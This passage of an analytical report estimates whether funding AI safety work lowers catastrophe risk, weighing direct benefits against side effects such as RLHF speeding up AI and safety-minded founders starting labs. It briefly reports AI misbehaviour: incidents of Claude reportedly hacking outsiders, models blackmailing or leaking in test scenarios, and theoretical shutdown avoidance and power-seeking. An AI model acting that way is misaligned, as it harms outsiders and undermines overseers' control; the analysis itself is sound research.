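For AI safety, though, the estimate of *s* may be the more reliable one, because people can see within months whether a safety method makes AI products better. The link from better products to a catastrophe is speculative, but so is the link from a safety method to a catastrophe averted. If the donor should cut her estimate of *d* to a fifth and her estimate of *s* to a half, *d* becomes 0.6 in a million and *s* becomes 2.5 in a million, so she should turn the project down.

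## How far can safety work move the probability of catastrophe?

A donor can discount an estimate of *d* only if she has one to begin with. Most of the existing estimates multiply four factors, though few of them spell out all four:

*d* = *B* × *a* × *f* × *m*

*B* is the baseline risk, the probability of an AI catastrophe if the work does not happen. *a* is the share of that risk that safety work of any kind could remove. *f* is the share of the removable risk that a particular field or programme does remove, and *m* is the share of that achievement due to one more person or dollar. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, half of it is removable, the field removes a fifth of the removable part, and an extra $1 million accounts for one ten-thousandth of what the field achieves. Then

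10% × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million

Nobody has measured any of the four. If a donor guesses one of them ten times too high, her estimate of *d* will also be ten times too high.

### Estimates from 2021 to 2023

Several simple models from 2023 estimate how much one more safety career would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe. They start from a field of about 350 people and a risk above 20%. The simplest assumes that growing the field to 10,000 people would lower the risk by ten percentage points and that all 9,650 newcomers would contribute equally, so each would lower it by about 10 in a million.

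Another model allows for diminishing returns by making the field's effect grow with the logarithm of its size. If a field of the ideal size *N* would lower the risk by *R*, a field of *n* people lowers it by *R* × ln *n* / ln *N*, and one more person adds about

*R* / (*n* × ln *N*)

If safety work could reduce the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and the field has 350 people against an ideal size of 100,000, the formula implies that each extra career lowers the probability by about 50 in a million. It also implies that the first 350 people have already lowered it by about 10 percentage points, because ln 350 is about half of ln 100,000. If that seems too much for so small a field to have achieved, the estimate for the next person is also doubtful, because it comes from the same formula.

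In a model where a tenth of researchers account for nine tenths of the same ten-point reduction in the probability of catastrophe, the average career lowers that probability by 286 in a million and the median career by only 31 in a million. More than 90% of researchers fall below the average, so a donor who funds a typical researcher gets about a ninth of the average reduction.

Other people started by asking what donors should pay to reduce risk. In 2021 one of them suggested that removing 0.01 percentage points of existential risk was worth $100 million, but probably not $1 billion, and that $10 billion was too much. He based the first figure partly on a past project that people had once thought not worth funding but later decided was. Donors can use such a price to decide what to accept, but it is not evidence that any available project can reduce risk at that price.

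To compare these figures, suppose that a safety career costs $5 million, or $200,000 a year for 25 years.

| Estimate | Risk removed per $1 million | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, 2021 | 1 in 100 million | Left out |
| Price of $100 million per 0.01 points, 2021 | 1 in a million | Not part of the price |
| Equal contributions, 2023 | 2 in a million | Left out |
| Diminishing returns, 2023 | 10 in a million | Left out |
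| Average of unequal contributions, 2023 | 57 in a million | Left out |

The highest figure is 5,700 times the lowest, and much of the gap comes from the baseline risk. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a risk of 0.1% and that $1 billion would remove 1% of it. If we keep their 1% but start from a risk of 20%, $1 million lowers the risk by 2 in a million, the same as the figure for equal contributions. This match doesn't confirm either figure, because both are products of round guesses. The rest of the gap comes from *m*. The bottom row divides the field's total effect by its size, whereas the row for diminishing returns counts only what the next person adds.

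Estimates for engineered pandemics are just as sensitive to the baseline. Thorstad describes a well-known model in which $250 billion of spending removes 1% of the risk. The model's three methods of estimating the baseline give results from 1.6 in a million to 2 in a hundred per century, a range of more than 10,000 to one. He also warns that a "1% reduction" may mean 1% of the existing risk or one percentage point. With a baseline of 0.1%, the second is a thousand times as large as the first.

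All the career models in the table give gross estimates, because they have no term for harm. The 2021 discussion of prices produced a net measure, which is the risk in a world without the hundred or so people who then researched existential risk, minus the risk in the actual world. The actual world contains everything those people caused, including any help they gave to AI companies, so the difference equals *d* − *s* for the whole community. One participant said he would be at least twice as worried about AI if the community and all its past work vanished. If the risk is now 10%, that implies a net reduction of at least ten percentage points. This is only one person's impression, but it does account for harm.

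The 2023 paper *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in "quality-adjusted research years" rather than changes in the probability of catastrophe. Its models, built for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, define one such year as a year's work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of standard ability. They weight other people's time by their ability and the relevance of their research, and treat research done a year later as 20% less valuable. According to these models, a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, cost $110,000 and produced 360 quality-adjusted research years, while a prize for detecting hidden malicious behaviour in AI models cost $65,000 and produced 26.

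A year of research is one twenty-fifth of a career, so with diminishing returns it would reduce the probability of catastrophe by about 2 in a million, and the workshop would have reduced it by 0.07 percentage points. That is about seventy times the reduction Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion, so the calculation is wrong somewhere, probably in more than one place. The workshop's research years may reduce risk much less than in the career models, and the workshop may have led to far fewer of them. The number of years can be checked by asking attendees what they went on to study, but a donor would still have to estimate how much risk a year of research removes and how much it creates.

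### A richer field and a higher bar

The field has much more money than it had in 2021, when the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. Thorstad (2026) mentions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that one group, the Future of Life Institute, received over $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. Growth like this makes *m* smaller. If the field had 3,500 people instead of 350, the logarithmic formula would give 5 in a million for the next career instead of 50 in a million.

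Recent work by economists and philosophers is mostly about how much to spend. Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that many experts put the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade at 0.3% or more. That is at least three times what Greaves and MacAskill assumed for a century. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies this without any appeal to the far future.

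Jones values a life at $10 million. The United States has about 340 million people, so by this standard $1 million is well spent if the net reduction in risk, *d* − *s*, is at least about 3 in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure is more than thirty times that, so the work would be worth its cost even if side effects cancelled nine tenths of the benefit.

### Why present risk is low

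Current AI systems may be safe mainly because their abilities are limited, which would make their safety weak evidence that safety work has a direct effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several risk assessments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In one review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and they did not think Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment. They worked only from that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not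 change.

We can treat the risk from a model as the product of three probabilities: *c*, that it is capable of causing a catastrophe; *u*, that it would try to if it could; and *e*, that its safeguards would fail to stop it. Alignment research is meant to lower *u*, and monitoring and control are meant to lower *e*. If *c* is one in a thousand, the risk is at most one in a thousand, even if the model is certain to try and has no safeguards. So a donor cannot credit alignment research for the low risk of 2026 models.

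Nor does it show that such research is useless. Suppose *u* is 10% and *e* is 50%. If *c* is one in a thousand, halving *e* lowers the risk by 25 in a million. If *c* is one half, it lowers the risk by 1.25 percentage points, which is 500 times as much. Nearly all of *d* therefore comes from systems that do not exist yet, and a method developed on today's models contributes much to *d* only if it still works on those systems.

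That time may be close. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 taking over research and development to be very low, because METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation suggested that the model could not do it. It also found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, again rated the catastrophic risk as low, but METR now thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

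The reviews are themselves safety work, and they are meant to reduce risk fairly directly. An evaluator notices that *c* has risen, and the company or a government takes precautions in time. This requires evaluators to be able to measure *c*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

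### One donor's share

At 1 in 100,000 per $1 billion, a gift of $10,000 lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten billion. Most of the gift's harmful side effects are proportionally small too, because they come through the work it funds. Suppose $1 billion of safety work has a direct effect of 10 in a million and side effects of 4 in a million. A gift of $10,000 funds one hundred-thousandth of this work, so its *d* is 1 in ten billion and its *s* is 0.4 in ten billion. In both cases, the direct effect is 2.5 times the side effects and so outweighs them.

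An organisation can't hire a tenth of a researcher, so most small gifts change nothing, but this doesn't affect how the direct effects of safety work compare with its side effects. If a post costs $100,000 and a $10,000 gift has a one in ten chance of deciding whether it is funded, the donor has a one in ten chance of causing the researcher's discoveries about deception and the same chance of causing whatever the researcher does to make AI more capable.

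The argument assumes that benefits and harms grow in proportion to the field, but they may not. Suppose the side effects of each extra career add 8 in a million to the risk, however large the field is. Under the logarithmic formula, the next career removes 50 in a million when the field has 350 people, so it is clearly worth funding. The two effects are equal at about 2,200 people. At 3,500, the next career removes only 5 in a million and so raises the risk on balance, though the field as a whole could still have lowered it a great deal. Side effects may have diminishing returns too, since the tenth paper on a training method probably helps AI companies less than the first. Either way, a donor needs to know what the next grant would do, and the field's average record is a poor guide to that.

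Some side effects don't depend on the amount of money. Suppose a well-known donor announces her $10,000 gift with a statement about how powerful AI could become, which has a one in a million chance of prompting a government to start a crash programme that raises the risk of catastrophe by one in a thousand. The expected increase in risk is one in a billion, ten times the direct effect of the gift. If she had given $10 million and made the same statement, the direct effect would have been a hundred times the expected harm. Founding an AI company is similar, because a few people's decision can have enormous effects and can't be scaled down the way a grant can. So the objection that side effects outweigh small direct effects is strong for public statements and one-off decisions, but very weak for an ordinary grant made quietly.

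### Estimates without feedback

Malaria charities can count deaths, but GiveWell's co-founder still wrote that the more closely its staff examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found. Donors to safety work have less evidence, because they can't run a trial on whether a catastrophe was averted. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* explains that testing an intermediate outcome, such as whether lobbying leads to new laws, seldom works either, because the samples are too small. Fellowships are a partial exception, because an evaluator can pool several cohorts.

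Without feedback, errors in estimates of *d* and *s* go uncorrected, and choosing the project that looks best favors those with flattering errors. Suppose a donor compares ten projects, each with *d* exactly equal to *s*, so none does any net good. Her estimates of *d* and *s* are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one in a million. The project that looks best will, on average, appear to lower the risk by about 2.2 in a million, because she will tend to pick one whose benefit she overrated and whose harm she underrated. The more projects she compares, the larger this overestimate becomes on average.

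The people who make the estimates are also a skewed sample. In the discussion of MichaelStJules's question about suffering risks, one commenter warned that people who have spent a lot of time on AI safety, the commenter included, are probably biased towards thinking the work helps. People who think it does harm have mostly left the field or never joined it, and have less reason to model its effects.

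Multiplying the factors can also inflate the answer when they depend on one another. Thorstad objects to the pandemic model partly because it multiplies separate estimates of the number of catastrophes and the number of lives at stake, although a riskier future holds fewer expected lives. *B* and *a* are probably dependent too, because the worlds in which AI is most dangerous may be those in which safety research achieves least. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the baseline risk is 2% and safety work can remove half of it. If it is hard, the baseline is 38% and safety work can remove a twentieth. The removable risk is then 1% in the easy case and 1.9% in the hard one, so its expected value is 1.45%. Multiplying the average baseline of 20% by the average removable share of 27.5% gives 5.5%, almost four times the correct figure.

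### Doubts about the baseline

The baseline probability of catastrophe is also often calculated as a product of probabilities. Carlsmith's argument for AI risk has six steps: (1) by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the misaligned systems seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity has lost all control; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. The risk is 26% if each step has a probability of 80% given the ones before, and 1.6% if each has a probability of 50%.

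In his 2026 paper, Thorstad challenges the steps about misalignment and power-seeking. He accepts that power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. But money would help him achieve most of his own goals, and he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems that would permanently disempower humanity to gain power. The usual examples of goals going wrong fall far short of that. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad argues that such examples often involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. When he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

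Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It implies that, for most possible goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open and therefore avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state while staying on leads to many. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland. So either the danger has an easy fix, or counting the available options is a bad way to predict what an agent will do.

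This is a good case against treating the theorem as proof of high risk. The evidence from GPT-4o is weaker, because a model's answer to a question about tumours may not match what it does when working on its own. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a critic's complaint about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress and later walked back. According to the complaint, the letter said that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders resulted from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Hacking is a long way from seeking control over humanity, and the cause is in dispute, but a model that can explain why hacking strangers is wrong may still do it. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, which leaves open how large it is.

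A lower baseline usually makes both *d* and *s* smaller, but not every side effect shrinks. Yum worried that aligned systems are easier for malicious people to control, and such people could use a system to kill everybody even if it doesn't seek power. Suppose a project's direct effect is 3 in a million, all from preventing AI systems from seizing power. Its side effects are 1 in a million from bringing such systems sooner and 1 in a million from misuse, so the project lowers the risk by 1 in a million. If power-seeking is ten times less likely than the donor thought, the direct effect falls to 0.3 in a million, but the side effects fall only to 1.1 in a million because the misuse risk is unchanged. The project then raises the risk by 0.8 in a million.

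## Has safety work sped up AI development?

Capability spillovers are the best-documented side effect of safety work. Safety work can also speed up AI when people who worry about AI risk start, fund or join the companies that build it, even if they produce no new method. In both cases, *s* depends on how much sooner an advance came because of safety work.

### Training on human feedback

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. A raw model only predicts how a text continues, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In RLHF, people pick the better of two answers from the model, over many such pairs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model by trial and error to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

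RLHF for language models began as a safety project. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) says he first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017 to work on it. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. He wanted to get this working so that researchers could move on to tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. In an early experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of video clips. A first attempt with language models in 2017 did not look promising, but a larger team tried again in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019. A follow-up seemed ready for production, and colleagues at OpenAI began putting it into products. RLHF later became a key part of training ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

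Christiano accepts that this sped up AI slightly. His "wild guess" is that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. (Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days.) He argues that safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He also expected companies to develop RLHF themselves once it mattered commercially, and thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

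ChatGPT had come out two months before Christiano published this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that no other company had set up its own version except Anthropic, which had many of the same staff. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had added about $10 billion to AI investment by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to its convenient chat interface and to earlier progress that the public had not noticed. He thought OpenAI could have done about as well by training the model on examples of good dialogue.

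The evidence on this point is thin. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the newer model was modestly better. But the two models may have learned from different data, and the older one already relied on human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how a chatbot would have done without human feedback. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. He believed, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he called the result economically unviable. Someone else argued that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

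Habryka and Christiano also estimated the size of the acceleration. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks in all. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does. If RLHF was responsible for half of that, it brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks.

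Christiano's main objection was that, under Habryka's way of assigning credit, the effects of all the important events of those years would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. He later conceded that the effects can add up to more than the total variation, because increases and decreases partly cancel. If 100 independent events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the total typically varies by √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, so many events could each have had a $10 billion effect.

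Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if nobody else would have. Christiano answered that most science mainly makes things happen sooner, and that the harm has to be compared with the benefits. Both replies are sound, but a defender who uses the first to limit the harm must limit the benefits in the same way. If companies would otherwise have adopted RLHF two years later, *s* includes two years of its commercial effects, and *d* includes only a two-year head start for the safety research that builds on it.

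Christiano himself thinks the best argument against the work's impact is that the head start was not very useful. Much of the research that was supposed to follow RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, did not work well with GPT-3. It needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to the companies and worked on methods that suited small models.

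Another defence of RLHF is that the alternative was worse. Christiano thinks companies would otherwise have used cruder tricks to make chatbots behave, making it harder for developers to change what they were training for. One critic thought the alternative was safer, because a model that only imitates human text stays close to what people would write, while a model trained for reward may drift far from it. Christiano suspects that the difference is small for equally useful models but says the question needs empirical study. If he is right, the early work may have added to *d*, though probably not much, by steering companies towards a method that is easier to adjust.

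### Safety benchmarks that track capability

RLHF may be famous because it is unusual, so a broader test is whether progress on safety and progress on capability are generally the same thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined this using benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They combined each model's results on tests of general ability into a single "capabilities score", the weighted average that captures most of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely the models' results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

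About half of the safety benchmarks followed it closely. The areas fell into three groups:

| As models become more capable | Areas of safety |
|---|---|
| Safety scores mostly rise | Alignment; scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge); truthfulness; resistance to a fixed set of trick inputs |
| Safety scores change little | Bias; resistance to attacks that adapt to the model; calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |
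| Safety scores mostly fall | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear); knowledge useful for making weapons |

The title refers to the worry that a company can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. The correlations suggest where spillovers are likely, but they don't show that safety research makes models more capable, because a larger model may do better on both kinds of test with no help from safety researchers. Suppose a donor pays a group to raise models' scores on a truthfulness test. The easiest way to do this may be to make the models more knowledgeable, which companies were going to do anyway, so *d* is close to zero and any effect on capabilities adds to *s*. If the group instead reduces sycophancy, it is working against the trend, and companies are less likely to get the same result from ordinary capability work.

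Later studies have given more mixed results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one, called R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, which mostly reflects how well a model catches unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test. So the same models' answers can look like a measure of capability or almost unrelated to it, depending on how researchers score them. The main score is also flawed, because a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, better than five of the 21 models with usable results.

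The correlation also depends on how many models are tested. Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.16 was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. They also found that models with more knowledge were better at completing tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives one reason safety can fall as capability rises: GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because, unlike GPT-2, it can help design weapons.

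*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and reports that those meant to test the same capability rank models in similar orders, while those meant to test the same aspect of safety often don't. This may be because safety has many dimensions. The "about half" figure applies only to the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues chose, so it doesn't mean that half of all safety research is capability research.

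### When ideas drive progress

Spillovers from research matter more if AI improves mainly through algorithmic progress rather than more computing power. Algorithmic progress produces a better model from the same amount of computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

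Suppose safety researchers supply 2% of the new ideas that make AI more capable, and nobody else would have supplied them in time. If ideas account for 30% of AI progress and computing power for the rest, safety research speeds up AI by 0.6%, or about two days a year. If ideas account for 80%, it speeds up AI by 1.6%, or about six days a year. The 2% is invented, and it could be far too high if companies quickly rediscover what safety researchers publish.

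Some of Kaplan's data concern the stage of training that includes RLHF. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text and measure its success by its "loss", which falls as the predictions improve. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar pattern across the industry. The best score on Epoch's own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started relying more on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering.

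This is a reason to think that Christiano's January 2023 estimate of a few days was too low. The skills people gained by running reinforcement learning on large language models for safety turned out to be valuable for making models smarter. But the connection is weak. The newer training mostly rewards correct solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, which doesn't require human preferences, and companies such as DeepMind had been experts in reinforcement learning for years.

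Kaplan also warned that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they might do more reinforcement learning instead, creating new risks for alignment. This counts somewhat against the defence that RLHF displaced something worse, although his warning covers all reinforcement learning, not only RLHF.

Much algorithmic progress may also come from better data, which safety research hardly touches. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. That is about 3.6 doublings from data and about 1.9 from designs and methods. If the same split held for AI as a whole, only about a third of algorithmic progress would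 come from the kind of idea a safety paper might contain.

It probably does not hold for AI as a whole. The two gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, whereas Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Patel and Han left out everything after pretraining, and their largest models used only 10¹⁹ operations. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large models much more than small ones. A safety group that tests its method on a small model could therefore underestimate how much the method would help a company with a thousand times the computing power.

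Researchers can limit spillovers by not publishing, but this makes their work harder to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions presumably made *s* smaller, but they also left outsiders less able to check METR's conclusions, which is much of the point of an independent review.

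Separating safety research from capability research in advance is difficult even for people trying to slow AI down. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, with an exemption for some narrowly defined safety work. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to show whether any particular activity will advance capabilities. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, and they suggest dropping the exemption if it proves hard to police.

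### Founding the companies

People worried about AI risk may have sped up AI more by helping to start AI companies than by publishing research. Christiano thinks the main argument that safety-minded people did harm is about their part in training language models and has little to do with RLHF. He disagrees with that argument too, but finds it more interesting to debate than the one about RLHF.

The link between safety work and AI development is older than any of today's leading AI companies. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under another name in 2000. The institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans. It turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that such an AI might wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky later introduced Demis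 Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to the institute's main donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, the first company with the declared mission of building artificial general intelligence.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The following year, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, partly because they feared what advanced AI might do and did not want Google alone to control it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership, which would give it a say in how OpenAI handled safety, to do more good than the money itself. In this report's terms, that influence was the direct effect, and any faster progress the money funded was a side effect.

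The grant made up nearly a quarter of OpenAI's total donations, which OpenAI later put at roughly $130 million. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion in 2015 but paid only a fraction of that. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so the grant can't have made much difference to what OpenAI could afford after that. It would have mattered most if, without it, OpenAI would have lost key staff or failed to attract Microsoft's investment.

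In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, including Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager. Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor to AI safety, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. In 2022 Anthropic received about $500 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then a prominent effective altruist. The LessWrong post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, the impression that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. Anthropic never made this a firm public promise, and according to Kaplan, some of its 2026 models did advance the frontier.

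The crucial ideas behind today's AI did not come from safety research. Christiano points out that ordinary Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on pretraining these models to generate text had no connection with alignment. But Radford was working at a company that concern about AI risk had helped to create, so his work was only partly independent of that concern. Google had also decided at first not to scale up language models aggressively. Without OpenAI as a rival, it might have kept to that decision for longer, and today's AI might have arrived later.

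However, Hassabis could probably have found another investor, and Musk and Altman had plenty of reasons besides fear of AI to start an AI company. AI was also attracting money as computers became cheaper and results improved. Christiano thinks such fundamentals usually decide when a technology arrives, while Habryka thinks more depends on particular people and events. Removing any one company might have delayed progress by months if Christiano is right, and it could have been years if Habryka is. Either delay would be far longer than the few days by which Christiano thinks his own research sped up AI.

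Defenders reply that safety-minded developers improved how the whole industry behaves. A recent example is Kaplan's article, which he wrote in response to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki had published the history of OpenAI's pretraining loss and proposed that companies agree on common limits, which none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return and proposed broader measurements, with independent evaluators inside the companies. Companies whose leaders had never worried about catastrophe probably would not have had this exchange. So far, though, they have exchanged only data and proposals. The benefit depends on whether they accept binding limits, while the acceleration has already happened. A reputation for caution can also affect regulators and customers.

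This history is more relevant to decisions such as whether to invest in a new AI company that promises to be careful, or whether to train researchers who are likely to join one. It is of little use to a donor choosing their next grant, because DeepMind and OpenAI already exist and a donation to a university group studying deception does not create a new competitor.

### What a month costs

Suppose a piece of safety work brings dangerous AI forward by *t* months, and that each month of preparation lowers the probability of catastrophe by *r*. The work then lowers the risk on balance only if

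*d* > *t* × *r*

Suppose *r* is 0.1 percentage points, which is close to McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year. Each lost month then raises the risk by 1,000 in a million. One estimate in the last section was that $1 million of safety work lowers the risk by 10 in a million. At that rate, offsetting one lost month would take $100 million of safety work.

A lost month may do less harm than this for two reasons. First, Christiano argues that if researchers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and companies would then have caught up quickly, so part of an early acceleration disappears later. Second, he expects most useful safety work to happen with systems close to the dangerous ones. If such systems arrive a month early, researchers can also start studying them a month early. If half of the acceleration disappears and 80% of useful preparation depends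 on having advanced systems, the remaining harm is 1/2 × 1/5, or a tenth, of the original.

The table applies both assumptions to the estimates for OpenAI's work, taking "a few days" as three.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Direct effect needed at full cost | Direct effect needed at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, his own work from 2017 to 2020 | 3 days | 0.01 points | 0.001 points |
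| Christiano, release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.02 to 0.09 points | 0.002 to 0.009 points |
| Habryka, release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 0.19 to 0.37 points | 0.02 to 0.04 points |

Suppose safety work as a whole has lowered the risk by ten percentage points and early RLHF research accounts for 1% of that, or 0.1 points. On Christiano's estimate of his own work, the research was clearly worthwhile. If RLHF instead brought dangerous AI forward by four to eight weeks, as half of Habryka's figure implies, and each lost month of preparation adds about 0.1 points of risk, the research had to lower the risk by 0.09 to 0.19 points to make up for the lost time, so it at best broke even. If a lost month adds only a tenth as much risk, the research was clearly worthwhile on either estimate. Their disagreement about ChatGPT therefore matters less than how much a month of early preparation is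 worth.

The discount is harder to justify for work done now. Christiano noted that few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week then did little harm. Many more people work on it today, and they have more capable models to study. If safety work speeds up the last stage of development, they also have less time to study each generation of models, as happens in a race.

Ordinary safety grants still have a wide margin. At full cost, a $1 million grant that lowers the risk by 10 in a million breaks even if it brings dangerous AI forward by about seven hours. Christiano estimates that $10 billion of AI investment brings AI forward by a week or two, which is one or two minutes per $1 million. To break even, safety research would have to speed up AI at least 200 times as much per dollar as direct investment in AI does.

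A rare discovery could use up that seven-hour margin. Suppose one grant in 1,000 leads to a discovery like RLHF that brings dangerous AI forward by six weeks. The expected acceleration is then about one hour per grant. At one grant in 100, it is about ten hours, and the average grant raises the risk. The benefit and harm are equal at about one in 140, or one in 1,400 if the field has grown tenfold and each grant achieves a tenth as much. A donor can improve these odds by avoiding projects whose success would give companies a generally better way to train models, and by choosing problems that get worse as models improve, such as sycophancy.

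## Does safety work make AI companies look safer or act more boldly?

Safety work can make a catastrophe more likely even if it never makes an AI system more capable. It may reassure regulators, investors and staff more than it should, or a safeguard may work and the company may move faster because of it. People argued fiercely about reassurance in 2026 but had hardly any measurements. Bolder behaviour has had less attention in AI, though there is a formal model of it, and economists have studied it in drivers for decades.

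### The dispute of 2026

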